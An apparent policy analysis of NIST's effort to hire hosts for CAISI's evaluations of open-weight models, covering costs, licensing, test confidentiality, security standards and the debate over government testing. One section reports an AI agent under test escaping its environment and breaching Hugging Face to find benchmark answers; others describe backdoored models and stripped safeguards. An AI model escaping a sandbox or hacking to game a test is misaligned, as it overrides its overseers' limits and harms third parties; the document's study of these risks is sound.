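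Newer GPUs could reverse the result. In vLLM's tests on GB300s, according to a user's summary on Hugging Face, Kimi K3 wrote 370 tokens a second for a single user, with a smaller model drafting text ahead of it. But GB300s cost more to rent. In general, renting makes sense for a tester that can keep fast GPUs busy, and paying by the token is better for short or irregular work.

CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud GPUs anyway, and it had scientific reasons to do so. A few thousand dollars is also little compared with the evaluators' salaries. The cost will matter more if token budgets keep growing. UK AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability, and it and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network, so ten attempts could use a billion.

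### What the market already offers

By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3, commercial hosts could meet NIST's deadline for a popular model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter on 27 July, the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot. The providers had a head start because Moonshot had worked with hosts and inference software developers before the release. A less prominent model, or one whose developer does not help, could take longer to host.

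Demand for hosting has also grown quickly. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the token traffic observed by the cloud company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Stripe bought OpenRouter that month for a reported $7.5 billion. NIST was therefore looking for a supplier in a market with many competitors, but where CAISI would be a small customer.

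Keeping a large catalogue loaded is expensive. At $2 per GPU-hour, one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 H200s costs about $23,000 a month. To cover that, the host would have to sell roughly 1.5 billion output tokens a month at Moonshot's price, ignoring income from input. Hosts therefore have little reason to keep an unpopular model running. NIST allowed for this by asking for a large selection "by default" and other models on demand. Loading a model on demand can be quick once the files and a working configuration are in place. The user's copy of Kimi K3 started in 13 minutes.

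NIST did not define high uptime. A service with 99.9% uptime is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and one with 99% uptime is down for more than seven hours. An interruption matters more to CAISI than to a chatbot user because an agent may be hours into a task. If the testing software can't resume the task, CAISI has to pay to run it again or risk recording the host's failure as the model's.

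### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due. They did not explain why Kimi K3's hosting setup had limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

Because of the timing, the institutes could not have downloaded the weights from a public site, so they must have used Moonshot's service or made some arrangement with Moonshot or one of its partners. Moonshot's service might have limited how many requests they could send. The institutes might also have been unwilling to show Moonshot some of their private tests. Either would explain a short list of tests, but there is no public evidence for one over the other.

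On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript software, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% in its own assessment, dated 8 July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

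On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. The two best American models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 in one. The institutes had turned off the American companies' filters for these tests, so those filters did not cause the gap.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even with no successes at arbitrary code execution, the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 7%. The institutes warned that Kimi K3's overall cyber score was less certain than other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone. Their error bars cannot account for how narrow that test is, and more attempts at it would not show whether Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking, such as breaking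 codes.

The institutes updated the page on 12 August but do not appear to have published a fuller assessment since. UK AISI's list of publications included none in late November, and the latest news item on NIST's page for the renamed center was still the GLM-5.2 assessment. The institutes may have done further tests without publishing the results.

The hosting setup can explain the limits of the July assessment, but not the lack of a later one. From 27 July, CAISI could have downloaded Kimi K3's weights and run its full set of tests, as it had for GLM-5.2. It would have needed about twice as much GPU memory as for GLM-5.2, but others had Kimi K3 running on rented hardware within days. By late October, assessing Kimi K3 was becoming less useful because Moonshot had announced a successor. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the successor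 as a further-trained version with three trillion weights. Evaluators had about 14 weeks to study Kimi K3 while it was Moonshot's best model.

### How a licence can limit hosting

Publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily give everyone the right to sell access to it. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the MIT License, which allows commercial use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, which requires some "Model as a Service" businesses, companies that sell access to models, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. The requirement applies if the business and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

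The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" and wrote that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. The threshold would even affect some of the small firms NIST hoped to find. A firm with annual receipts of $30 million would need Moonshot's agreement to host Kimi K3 for CAISI.

Outlook Business reported that Moonshot was seeking a share of hosting revenue from large American technology companies and had reportedly signed some revenue-sharing deals with smaller cloud platforms. Sharing revenue leaves a host less room to cut prices, which may be one reason most hosts matched Moonshot's prices.

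For CAISI, the licence weakens one advantage of open weights, independence from the developer. Moonshot could refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI's host, or take weeks to negotiate one. CAISI could avoid this problem by hosting the model itself, since it doesn't sell access to models and TechInformed notes that the licence's conditions do not apply to internal use. A cloud company that only rents out GPUs is probably unaffected too, since its customer supplies and runs the model. The direct GPU access that NIST requested in March, four months before Kimi K3's release, would therefore be useful for licensing as well as technical reasons.

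### Where the requirements conflict

Hosts can offer low prices because they share GPUs among many customers and keep them busy. To give CAISI capacity at a moment's notice, a host must either keep GPUs idle or take them from other customers. This conflict is worst just after a major release, when CAISI most wants to test the model and other customers want to try it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling.

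NIST did not want to reserve "all needed inference capacity in advance", which suggests that it might reserve some. CAISI could rent enough GPUs for one copy of a new model and pay by the token for anything beyond that. For Kimi K3, renting 16 H200s at $2 an hour each would cost about $5,400 for a week. CAISI could also accept slower service at busy times, because benchmark questions don't need instant answers and a host could run many of them overnight.

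Hosting a model quickly can also conflict with running it accurately, because a host that waits for corrected templates and software may miss NIST's deadline. NIST allowed a few business days, so a host could use the first day for checks and still be on time if the developer's files and the inference software work by then.

To offer the discount for repeated input, a host has to keep the processed text between an agent's requests, but NIST also required hosts not to retain inference data. A strict reading of that requirement would rule out the discount and could make the example benchmark on V4 Pro more than 20 times as expensive. A host could hold the text in memory while the agent is working and then delete it, if NIST did not count that as retaining data.

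## Confidentiality and security of the tests

In both versions of the notice, NIST required hosts not to retain inference data. It did not define "inference data" or explain how a host should prove it had deleted the data. The March revision added detailed security standards, which mostly govern who can get into a host's systems.

### What a host could learn from CAISI's traffic

Four of the twelve benchmarks CAISI used on GLM-5.2 are private. They are PortBench, the agent-hijacking test HijackEval, and two sets of requests on cyberattacks and sensitive biology.

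A commercial host running these tests would receive PortBench's original programs and the model's rewritten versions, but not the hidden test cases, which CAISI runs afterwards. It would also see the hijacking attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to each model, and which of them worked. In the biology tests, it would receive both the questions and the model's answers, and a detailed answer could be more dangerous than the question.

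A host could also work out many results before CAISI published them, because the other eight benchmarks are public and the host could grade much of the model's work itself. Some investors would pay to see those results early, since Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong and the company was worth about $65 billion on 17 July 2026.

Retained prompts could also spoil a benchmark. Suppose that a private test has 100 questions, and that a new model would normally answer 40 of them correctly. A host keeps CAISI's prompts and later sells a collection of stored prompts to the model's developer as training material. The collection includes 30 of the questions. CAISI never sent the answers, but the developer pays experts to write them, not knowing where the questions came from. If the model learns all 30 answers and gets 40% of the other 70 questions right, it scores

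30 + (0.4 × 70) = 58.

The extra 18 points would look like progress, and they equal about half the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on PortBench.

### Deleting data and never seeing it

A host has access to every prompt while processing it, even if it deletes the prompt afterward. Encryption protects the text on its way to the host, but the host's servers normally have to decrypt it before the software can split it into tokens. The prompt, the processed text and the answer then sit in the servers' memory while the GPUs work, and an administrator with enough access could copy them.

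Hosts also have to log how many tokens each customer uses, and on which model, to bill them. Those logs alone would show that CAISI was testing a particular model, and roughly how heavily. Some hosts also store prompts for a time to detect abuse or diagnose faults. A crash can write the contents of memory to disk, and a backup can preserve a file after the host deletes the original. NIST's phrase "inference data" could cover all of this or only the prompts and answers.

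No customer can prove that a host kept no copy of the tests. CAISI could ask for the right to inspect the host's settings, logs and backups, or have an auditor do so. It could also plant decoys, such as questions about an invented chemical with an invented melting point, and check whether later models give that melting point. A model that gave it would reveal a leak. Even if none did, the host might have kept the prompts without anyone training on them.

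Some recent GPUs offer stronger protection, called confidential computing. They keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the hardware and produce a signed record of the software running in that area, which the customer can check before sending anything. NIST did not ask for confidential computing. Direct GPU access would let CAISI control the logs and erase the disks itself, although the cloud company would still own the machines.

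CAISI already accepts some exposure of its private tests. It used cloud APIs to test GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench, a private benchmark, so outside companies' systems have processed the questions. Strict rules for the hosts of open-weight models would guard against only one of the ways those questions could leak.

### The security standards added in March

The main standard NIST added is SP 800-171 Revision 3, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). It defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Its requirements fall into 17 families, including access control, staff screening and incident response.

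NIST applied the standard to equipment that stores, processes or transmits controlled unclassified information (CUI), but did not say whether CAISI's prompts and results qualify. A benchmark is not automatically CUI because it is private. If the prompts and results are not CUI, a host could meet this requirement without applying the standard to them.

Ross and Pillitteri exclude from the standard companies that operate a system on an agency's behalf, which must instead follow the federal law on agencies' own information systems. The standard probably covers a host that sells CAISI the same API it sells everyone else. It is less clear whether it covers a company that gives CAISI direct GPU access by managing a dedicated system for it.

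Revision 3 leaves some details open, such as how often an organization must update its sign-in protections (Smithers, *Whatever Happened to NIST SP 800-171r3*). NIST did not specify these details in the notice, so a company could not know exactly what it would have to do.

NIST worded its other three security requirements without limiting them to CUI.

The first is encryption that meets FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles the keys. A laboratory must test a module before the government validates it. In March 2026, many validations under the older FIPS 140-2 were still active, and NIST planned to move them to a historical list on 21 September. NIST warned buyers that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years. It still supported using FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems, but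 the hosting notice made no exception for them.

NIST also required phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, often a code sent to a phone. If someone types that code into a fake website, an attacker can use it to sign in to the real one. Phishing-resistant methods use a cryptographic key tied to the real site's address, so a fake site receives nothing an attacker can use. This protects the accounts of people who manage the service. It does less to protect the automated requests that make up most of an evaluation, because programs usually identify themselves with a secret API key, which a thief can copy and use without signing in.

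All equipment, storage and processing must be in the United States. A host with data centers abroad could not send CAISI's requests there when its American GPUs were busy, which makes the demand for rapid scaling harder to meet. The rule does not mention the host's ownership or its staff's citizenship.

### What the preferred certifications would prove

FedRAMP, the first of NIST's three preferred certifications, is the government's program for assessing the security of cloud services, so that one agency can reuse an assessment done for another. Each authorization covers a defined service, so a company could have one for its storage product but not for a new GPU service.

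In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period, typically several months to a year. The report could be the best available evidence that a company deletes data, if the auditor tested the relevant controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality, so CAISI would have to read the report and not just check that one exists.

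The third, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is a program for defense contractors, and Level 2 is for those that handle CUI. According to *About CMMC*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Level 2 is based on the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 Revision 2. NIST replaced that version with Revision 3 in May 2024, so CMMC Level 2 would not by itself show that a host met Revision 3, the standard in NIST's notice.

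ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, counts 97 controls in Revision 3, down from 110 in Revision 2, but says the number of separate requirements within them rose from 110 to 297. In *Closing the Gaps*, BDO expects that the Pentagon would need new rulemaking to move to Revision 3.

Latham & Watkins' *Pentagon Issues Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements for Defense Contractors* describes two versions of Level 2, one in which contractors assess themselves and one in which an accredited outside firm assesses them. NIST did not say which it preferred. A company that assesses itself can hold conditional status with some requirements unmet, provided it meets them within 180 days.

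On 13 July 2026, four months after the revised notice, the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase. It kept self-assessments but dropped its plan to require outside certification, which was due to start on 10 November. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program.

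### Risks in the downloaded files

A model can be dangerous even if its host is perfectly secure. The weights cannot open a network connection, so Z.ai does not receive the prompts when CAISI runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

The files that come with the weights need more care. Some releases include code that the inference software must run to load a new type of model. Some older formats for storing weights can also carry commands that run when someone opens the file, so many developers now use a format called safetensors. A chat template is also a small program. A tester can reduce these risks by reading the code and loading the model on a machine with no internet access.

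An attacker could also take over a developer's account or the download site and replace the model's weights with altered ones. CAISI could detect this with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. CAISI would need to get the correct checksum from a source the attacker did not control, such as the developer's own website.

A checksum cannot detect a backdoor that the developer trained into the original weights. For example, a model might write insecure code only when the prompt mentions a particular company, and pass every ordinary test. A backdoored model running as an agent could also leak data by writing a command that sends the data out. Blocking outside connections from the environment where the agent runs its commands would prevent most such leaks.

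SP 800-171 Revision 3 covers supply chain risk, so a host that followed it would have some process for vetting what it installs. That process is unlikely to find a backdoor in hundreds of billions of weights, and looking for one is CAISI's job.

### The Hugging Face breach

CAISI downloads weights from Hugging Face, which suffered a serious breach in July 2026. The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent was looking for answers that would help it pass the benchmark.

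Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. According to a timeline the company published later, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The agent also read some technical records of search queries.

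SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that network restrictions blocked OpenAI's agent from Hugging Face's main database, and that the five datasets were in a separate internal one. OpenAI had first said that its models reached the production database.

The public evidence therefore gives no reason to think that the breach altered any weights CAISI used, though it does not rule out every change. Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorized package does not prove that the agent lacked the access to publish one. CAISI could settle the question for GLM-5.2 if it kept the copy it tested, by comparing that copy's checksum with that of the files now on the site. It dated its assessment 8 July, the day before the attack began, so it must have downloaded the model before the attack.

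The breach harmed the secrecy of tests more than the safety of models. A model under evaluation searched for the answers and found them in storage, where a rule against keeping inference data would not have protected them. CAISI also gives capable models hacking tasks, so it has to secure both the environment in which an agent works and the host that runs the model.

Renting GPUs would give CAISI more to secure. The agent launched its attack from a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Forlini reported that the agent had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Similarly, a mistake in CAISI's setup could expose the tests even if the cloud company met all of NIST's requirements.

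Hugging Face's response also shows an advantage of self-hosting. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which kept the stolen credentials and other evidence in-house. A commercial provider's safeguards could also block CAISI's cyber and biology prompts, and sending the prompts would expose sensitive material to the provider.

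### Who the requirements might exclude

The Pentagon's experience suggests that security rules like these can shrink the pool of suppliers. The department suspended the second phase of CMMC after government research indicated that the requirements would drive many businesses out of defense work (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the reasons included prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, and critics of the program said it hit smaller firms hardest (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026).

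The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon was going to make outside certification compulsory for many contractors, while NIST only expressed a preference. But a preference can still decide a close competition, and a host without the certification did not have time to get it before the award. BDO says preparing for Level 2 usually takes 12 to 15 months. A company that started on the day of the March revision would have finished in March 2027 at the earliest, at least eight months after the latest award date NIST gave.

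It is unclear from the public record how many inference companies hold these certifications, and therefore how far the preference narrowed the field. Large cloud companies that already serve the government are the most likely to have them. Specialist hosts often offer new models sooner, and some may be small enough to qualify for the set-aside that NIST was considering.

A host could lower the cost of compliance by separating the equipment that handles CUI from the rest of its business. Ross and Pillitteri allow this, and the standard then applies only to the separate part and whatever protects it. CAISI could divide its own work in a similar way, sending the eight public benchmarks to an ordinary commercial host and running the four private ones on GPUs it controls. The host could still learn some results early, but it would never see the private questions, and a small company could do the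 work without meeting most of the March security requirements.

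## Whether the government should test open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, when NIST's hosting award was due, people in Washington were arguing about whether the government should test open-weight models. The argument is hard to follow because people use "testing" for two different activities.

Government testing can be a review before a model's release or a measurement after it. In a review, a developer gives the government a model that the public doesn't have yet, and the findings can lead the developer to delay the model, change it or limit who gets it. Measurement after release can inform companies and officials, but it cannot alter the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

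NIST wanted hosts that could run new models within a few business days after release, so it was seeking them for measurement, as in CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 falls between measurement and a check before release, because Moonshot was already selling access to the model but did not release the weights until four days later. In principle, Moonshot could have held the weights back because of the findings.

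### From the June order to the July assessments

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance.

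The order mentions neither open-weight models nor CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but NIST is not a lead agency. That was a demotion for CAISI, which had led the government's evaluation of frontier models for national security risks under the AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the agencies defined covered models too narrowly.

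A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the two officials to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

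CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment, with UK AISI, on 23 July. Perhaps the instruction did not cover Chinese models, or someone relaxed it after Budd's letter. Both assessments included results for American models, so a ban on publishing any findings about them cannot have been in full force.

CAISI then appears to have stopped publishing model evaluations. Members of Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released its reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. In October, Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI.

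### What the August exemption covers

On 4 August, administration officials met AI companies to explain the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) is a single sentence based on two sources. Longer reports of the same meeting suggest that the officials' message was narrower than it appears in the Reuters report. Read alone, that report seems to mean that CAISI would have no more open-weight models to test and so would no longer need a host.

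Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the White House framework asks only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to volunteer them for testing before release, and that it exempts American companies' open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models and mentioned no limit by country. The Chinese news site Guancha, summarizing a Bloomberg report in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), wrote that officials had told companies that Chinese developers' open-weight models would also be exempt.

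These accounts are compatible, since a framework limited to closed American models leaves out every open-weight model, whoever made it. All three concern the framework, which deals with review before release, and none reports a decision to end measurement after release. Open-weight models from any country are therefore most probably exempt, but only from review before release. Reuters' sentence fits this reading if its sources were talking about the framework, which was the subject of the meeting.

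Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the government might later review an exempt model if its abilities improved greatly.

Outsiders cannot check any of this against the framework's text, which the White House had still not released when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The government replied that all 60 pages it had found were exempt, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to a Bot Mutiny report linked in the site's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

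The exemption changes little for Chinese developers. A voluntary American program could not have bound them, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. The exemption matters more to American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia and OpenAI.

### The case for testing

The strongest argument for reviewing open-weight models before release is that nobody can recall the weights afterward. A company can withdraw a closed model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced hacking abilities. A similar order would do nothing about weights that thousands of people had already copied. The last chance to act on a dangerous finding is therefore before the developer publishes the weights, yet the framework leaves out open-weight models.

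Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models, Guancha reported. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones, so it could gain if open releases slowed, though the proposal would apply to Anthropic too.

The proposal's main weakness is that American law can't compel a developer in China to submit a model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and published their findings on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Mandatory review would miss the open-weight models most likely to be dangerous, unless a Chinese developer chose to cooperate.

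The best argument for testing open-weight models is how many Americans already depend on them. The committees reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

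Bot Mutiny reported that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers or had a commercial agreement with them. They therefore had no contract that would let them demand security tests. Few of the smaller companies that download the same models could run CAISI's tests themselves. Budd's letter similarly said that CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

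Measurement can also warn network defenders. If tests show that a free model can now find flaws that only closed models could find six months ago, defenders know that many more attackers will soon have the same ability. In the joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two chairmen described break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October. Public reports had attributed the break-ins to an attacker using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

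### The case against review

Cairncross has argued against binding rules of any kind. According to Guancha, he told a security conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would stifle growth and innovation and be out of date within 48 hours of being completed. He also praised American open-source AI and said the administration wanted to support it.

Much of the technology industry wants the government to avoid early restrictions on open models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July from 32 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's count, more than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic, Google and xAI had not signed when Guancha published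 its article on 5 August. Some signers have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the GPUs that run open models and Microsoft rents out GPUs.

The signers argued that open models increase competition and reduce customers' dependence on a single supplier. They also warned that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In July, Hugging Face's staff had to use GLM-5.2 to analyze an attack after commercial providers' safeguards blocked the work, which supports the signers' argument.

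A review could also burden open developers more than closed ones. The executive order assumes that a company releases a model in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and finally to the public. A closed developer can sell limited access while it waits. A developer of open weights can add a private stage too, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published if the review goes badly. Small developers would also find it harder to pay for the lawyers and security staff to handle a review.

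It is also unclear which versions of a model the government should review, since an altered copy can be more dangerous than the original. Bot Mutiny reported that, in an assessment cited by the House committees, someone cut the refusal rate of a recent model by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The government would soon have thousands of models to test if it reviewed every copy. If it reviewed only the original, it would need to test it with the safeguards removed to learn much about the copies.

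Opponents sometimes add that nobody can recall released weights, whatever a test finds. This is a fair reason not to expect too much of testing, but it makes review before release more valuable. Their better argument is about competition. If American developers had to wait for a review and Chinese developers did not, American customers might download a Chinese model that the government had not reviewed.

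These are weak reasons not to test open models. CAISI's tests of a published model don't delay its developer or require any paperwork from it. The industry letter was about restrictions, and its signers said one advantage of open models is that outside researchers can examine them. The signers could still worry that frightening results would lead to restrictions later, but that would be a reason to design the tests well.

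### Whether to classify the results

People who want testing also disagree about who should see the results. The executive order classifies the process of measuring hacking abilities and puts the NSA's director in charge of the main decision. Secrecy is useful because attackers can use a published score to choose which free model to download, and developers can use details of the tests to train for them. The NSA can also compare a model's abilities with what it secretly knows about adversaries' targets and methods.

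Secrecy works better for reviewing closed models than for measuring open ones. If the NSA finds a problem in an unreleased closed model, it can tell the developer privately, and the developer can fix it. When a model is already public, every company that runs it also needs the warning, and most of those companies have no access to classified reports. Classification also carries a security risk, because collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

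Budd wanted both kinds of work. He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that CAISI's publications also helped outside researchers and companies. CAISI has already shown one way to combine the two, by publishing its PortBench scores while keeping the test private. It could withhold working exploits and the most detailed biology results and still tell companies how easily an attacker can hijack a model.

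### Who supervises the testers

Published test results are less useful if readers doubt that the testers were free to report what they found. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited six months earlier to help manage the center. The Associated Press story in November, citing two anonymous former officials, described a looser arrangement in which officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

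Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make these decisions. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more funding and support, though the company did not necessarily take a side on who should supervise it.

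Cairncross has a clear conflict of interest. His office hosted the August meeting on the framework, and he has publicly backed American open models. He would also supervise people whose measurements could show that exempting such models was a mistake. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But if the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its findings with other laboratories' results.

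Moving the officials back to the Commerce Department would not make CAISI fully independent either, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also answers to the president and used the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. Wherever its staff work, CAISI could protect its credibility more directly by publishing its list of tests in advance and releasing results on a fixed schedule.

### What Congress and industry asked for

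Members of Congress wanted more of this work even before the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI. In May 2025, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China committee asked Lutnick to give the institute a larger role in understanding Chinese AI (House Select Committee on China, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). In September 2026, The Star reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The government could hardly publicize those risks credibly without publishing some evaluations.

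The House committees' joint report is the most detailed of these efforts. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies had a good alternative to expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists systematic evaluation of Chinese models among the report's 12 recommendations. The others include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

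The committees also warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cited researchers who found that some models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A standard programming benchmark would miss that, so an evaluator would have to give the model the same task many times, with and without the sensitive topic, and compare the security of the code.

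The report also includes a hint that the government was still testing open-weight models after it stopped publishing. The chairmen wrote that in September an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, and that NIST had identified Z.ai's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This probably wasn't GLM-5.2, which had scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in July, so NIST seems to have tested a newer model. But the chairmen did not date NIST's finding, and they may have combined an older statement about GLM-5.2 with the September news.

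The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, says the assessment should cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 31 days after the model's release, so a 72-hour assessment could be only a first screening, with longer tests to follow.

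On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* on an appeal from the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies. The group said that businesses across many sectors benefit from open-weight models, including through lower AI costs. Lawmakers could preserve access and still fund evaluations, because a company choosing a model on price also needs to know its weaknesses.

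### How the decisions affect the need for hosting

CAISI still needs companies to host models after the August exemption, and the exemption could increase that need. If American developers don't submit open-weight models for review, CAISI may have to wait for their public release, as it usually does with Chinese models. Developers could still share weights early under their separate agreements with CAISI.

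Shorter deadlines would require more than NIST asked for. If a Chinese company released a model on a Friday morning, a 72-hour deadline would expire on Monday morning, but a host with "the first few business days" to prepare the model might not have it running until Tuesday. To meet the deadline, CAISI would need GPUs and staff ready over the weekend.

Systematic evaluation would also require CAISI to test more models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 ended 22 days after the model's release. If CAISI took that long over each of DoorDash's 25 model families, testing them one at a time would take about 18 months. Many of those models are probably smaller and easier to run than GLM-5.2, but a host with a large catalogue would still save CAISI's staff from having to set up every model themselves.

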